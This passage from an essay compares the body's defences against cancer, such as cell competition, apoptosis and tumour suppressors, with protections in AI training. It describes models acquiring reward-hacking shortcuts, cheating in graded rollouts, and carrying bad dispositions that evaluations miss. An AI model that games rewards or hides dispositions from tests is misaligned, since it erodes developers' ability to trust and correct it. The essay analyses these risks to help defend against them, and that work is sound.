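The biologist Josh Mitteldorf, who also builds mathematical models of aging, rejected the conclusion. He argues in *In the press this week* (2017) that a model can show that something is possible but can't prove something impossible, because nature may not obey its assumptions. Many trees and some sea animals become less likely to die as they get older, and Mitteldorf puts the age of Pando, a grove of connected aspens, at 80,000 years. He also disputes that mutations in body cells contribute much to human aging.

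Nelson and Masel had already conceded part of this. Their model doesn't specify how fast the decline must be, so it is compatible with an organism that lasts for millennia. They also suggest that plants might do so well because rigid tissue keeps their cancer cells from moving around, so cheating does less harm and the plant can tolerate more competition among its dividing cells.

Another reply, from Cheong and colleagues, appealed to Parrondo's paradox, in which alternating between two losing strategies can produce a winning one. A body might let its cells compete when failing cells build up and stop the competition when cheaters do. Nelson and Masel answered in *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo’s paradox* (2018), and their original paper had already argued that varying the level of competition can only slow the decline. In the model in *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms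 via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, alternation lengthened life and delayed cancer, which is consistent with their argument. *Intercellular competitive growth dynamics with microenvironmental feedback* (2023) likewise found that a little competition greatly extended an organism's life and that too much shortened it.

Nelson and Masel's argument depends on most mutations damaging either vigor or cooperation, but not both. If uncooperative cells were usually weak too, competition would remove both faults together. They think this happens for a while in the thymus, where fresh cells from the bone marrow compete with cells that have divided many times and deteriorated in both respects. The benefit lasts only while fresh cells keep arriving, and the stem cells that produce them eventually deteriorate too.

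### What suppression costs a learner

In a trained model, vigor corresponds to skill, and cooperation corresponds to doing what the designers want even where the reward doesn't require it. Nelson and Masel's argument then implies that weakening selection among dispositions will also make the model slower to acquire useful ones and less able to keep them.

The upkeep part applies only during training. A tissue deteriorates if its cells stop competing, but a stored checkpoint doesn't change, so a developer who stops training loses only future improvements. The thymus's solution also loses its limit, because a checkpoint can be copied indefinitely, though the copies lack whatever the model learned later. But while training continues, updates for one task can damage skills that the current reward doesn't maintain. The networks in the ungrokking experiments lost a general solution this way.

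Unlike a cooperative cell, which always gives up some growth, a well-behaved model gives up reward only where the reward is flawed. With a perfect reward, it would give up nothing, and there would be no reason to limit selection. The dilemma therefore gets worse as the reward gets less accurate, and longer training calls for weaker selection or a more accurate reward.

The equation that Reflection AI used to forecast Beam's behavior illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose a useful skill and an unwanted disposition each start in 10 percent of rollouts, independently, and the skill has five times the advantage. By the time the skill reaches 90 percent, the unwanted disposition has reached about 17 percent. Learning at half the speed takes twice as long and ends at the same percentages. Stopping halfway keeps the unwanted disposition to 13 percent but leaves the skill at 50 percent. Halving only the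 unwanted disposition's advantage also keeps it to 13 percent, while the skill still reaches 90 percent.

So weakening selection for a known fault interferes with learning much less than weakening selection in general does. The experiments by Kaczér and colleagues fit this, since a few well-chosen examples interfered less with useful learning than a general penalty did. But a developer can target only faults that someone has thought of. General suppression covers the rest, though it slows learning.

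### Protections that evolution has tested

Natural selection has refined the body's protections over an enormous number of animals. *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species* (Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 species of birds and mammals, whose evolution spans more than 150 million years. It identified 3,206 genes in which natural selection was associated with changes in how common tumors are, and over 80 percent of these were linked to fewer tumors. By contrast, developers may use a training recipe for only a few full-scale runs before replacing it.

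Dogs may show what happens when body size increases faster than protection against cancer evolves. Breeders established most modern European breeds within the last 200 years, some of them at very large sizes. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) compared these breeds with seven of more ancient ancestry. At the same weight, the ancient breeds lived 1.3 years longer on average. They also had smaller litters (6.9 puppies rather than 7.9 at 50 kilograms), as expected if better cancer suppression reduces reproduction.

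In modern dog breeds, the share of deaths due to cancer rose from 17 percent at a body weight of 10 kilograms to 29 percent at 50 kilograms. It seemed to fall with size in ancient breeds, but da Silva had cancer data for only three of them, so it remains tentative that the modern breeds' cancer defenses lagged behind breeding for size. If that explanation is right, AI has a similar problem. Models change much faster than dogs do, so a safeguard tuned on one model could be badly out of date on the next.

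Unlike natural selection, developers can compare training recipes deliberately, try them on small models and go back to an earlier version when one fails. They can also try to prevent harm that natural selection does little to reduce, such as cancer in animals too old to reproduce. But they are at a disadvantage in judging success, because they choose recipes partly by evaluations that a model with a bad disposition might pass. Natural selection doesn't depend on a test, since an animal that dies young of cancer leaves fewer offspring. If developers keep adjusting a recipe until its models pass the same evaluations, they may end up selecting for bad dispositions that the evaluations miss.

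This matters most for protections that need precise adjustment, such as a judge's threshold or the wording of an inoculation prompt. A crude copy can be worse than no protection, as the shortest hierarchy was in the simulations by Pepper and colleagues. Discarding an adapter or grading code in a fresh environment needs much less tuning.

### Updates that have a direction

Mutations arise whether or not they help a cell, and selection acts on them afterward. Gradient descent calculates which way to change a model's parameters and can adjust billions of them in one step. A cell that needs three particular mutations usually has to acquire them one at a time, and a protection can stop it at any stage. But a model trained on examples of a three-step shortcut can become more likely to take all three steps at once.

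Reinforcement learning still involves some trial and error, because the model has to produce a behavior before the reward can strengthen it. If a shortcut requires three unrelated steps, each with a 1 percent chance, it will appear in one rollout in a million. This resembles the body's protection against cancers that need several mutations, but it is weaker. Beam's 100 million or more rollouts would include about 100 examples of such a shortcut. If any of the steps earned reward on its own, the full shortcut would soon become more common.

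Protections that reduce the supply of variants, as DNA repair does, are much less effective in AI training, because a developer who blocks changes might also block useful ones. In the body, a cell must lose both copies of a tumor suppressor gene before that gene's protection fails. Training has no reliable equivalent, since one update can weaken two safeguards together if both reduce the reward.

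Taking away a disposition's advantage remains effective, because the direction of an update depends on the reward. Developers may also have an opportunity that a body lacks, because they can inspect an update before they apply it, as Deng and colleagues did when they confined training to directions seen in clean runs. A cell can't check in advance whether a mutation will lead to cancer.

### Dispositions that share parameters

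Each cell carries its own genome, so the body can kill one cell and leave its neighbor unharmed. But a model's dispositions share parameters. Nobody can count them the way a pathologist counts cells, and the boundaries between them depend partly on how an observer describes the behavior. A critic could fairly say that a model has no population for selection to act on.

The mathematics of selection doesn't require separate organisms, only alternatives whose frequencies change according to how well they perform. Rollouts provide these, and Reflection AI's forecasts of reward worked reasonably well on that basis. But the success of those forecasts doesn't justify copying every protection against cancer, because some protections act on the physical boundary between cells, which rollouts lack.

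The lack of a boundary around each disposition most weakens the comparison with apoptosis, so pruning and unlearning are imperfect substitutes for it. A model also has no crypts to confine a disposition that has taken over, and no neighboring clones to push it out. Developers can create real boundaries by putting new learning in a separate adapter or training several models independently. The objection doesn't apply to those protections or to restarting from random parameters, although distillation can carry dispositions from one model to another.

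Sharing can make correction easier as well as harder. An update that penalizes cheating in graded rollouts may reduce cheating elsewhere, whereas killing one mutant cell does nothing to a similar mutant in another organ. If learning to do a task well usually made a model more honest, training could improve skill and cooperation at the same time, and Nelson and Masel's dilemma would be much milder. But emergent misalignment shows that bad traits can also spread together.

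### Selection that developers want

The most serious difference between a healthy tissue and a model is that the model has to improve, and it learns what developers want through selection among its behaviors. A protection that can work very well in an intestine by making selection ineffective would therefore be useless for a model. This is an argument against small effective populations, strong penalties for moving away from the starting model, and any other measure that treats all changes alike.

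Animals improve mainly through selection among whole bodies. Developers could imitate this by training many models briefly and choosing among them with a separate test. But picking one model out of 1,000 provides at most about ten bits of information, while a model can learn from millions of graded rollouts in a single training run. Selection among models could help developers reject a bad model, but it would be far too slow a way to teach a model mathematics.

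The immune system does learn through selection among its own cells. During an infection, the cells that will make antibodies gather in small structures in the lymph nodes and mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal. They then compete to bind the invader, and most of those that bind poorly die by apoptosis. After a few weeks, the body's antibodies bind the invader much better than they did at the start.

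The body limits this process to certain cells, places and times, and directs most of the mutations to the genes it needs to improve. A developer could similarly train only an adapter, for a limited period, with a reward that people have checked carefully. The body's method is still risky, because the mutations sometimes hit other genes, and many lymphomas begin in these cells.
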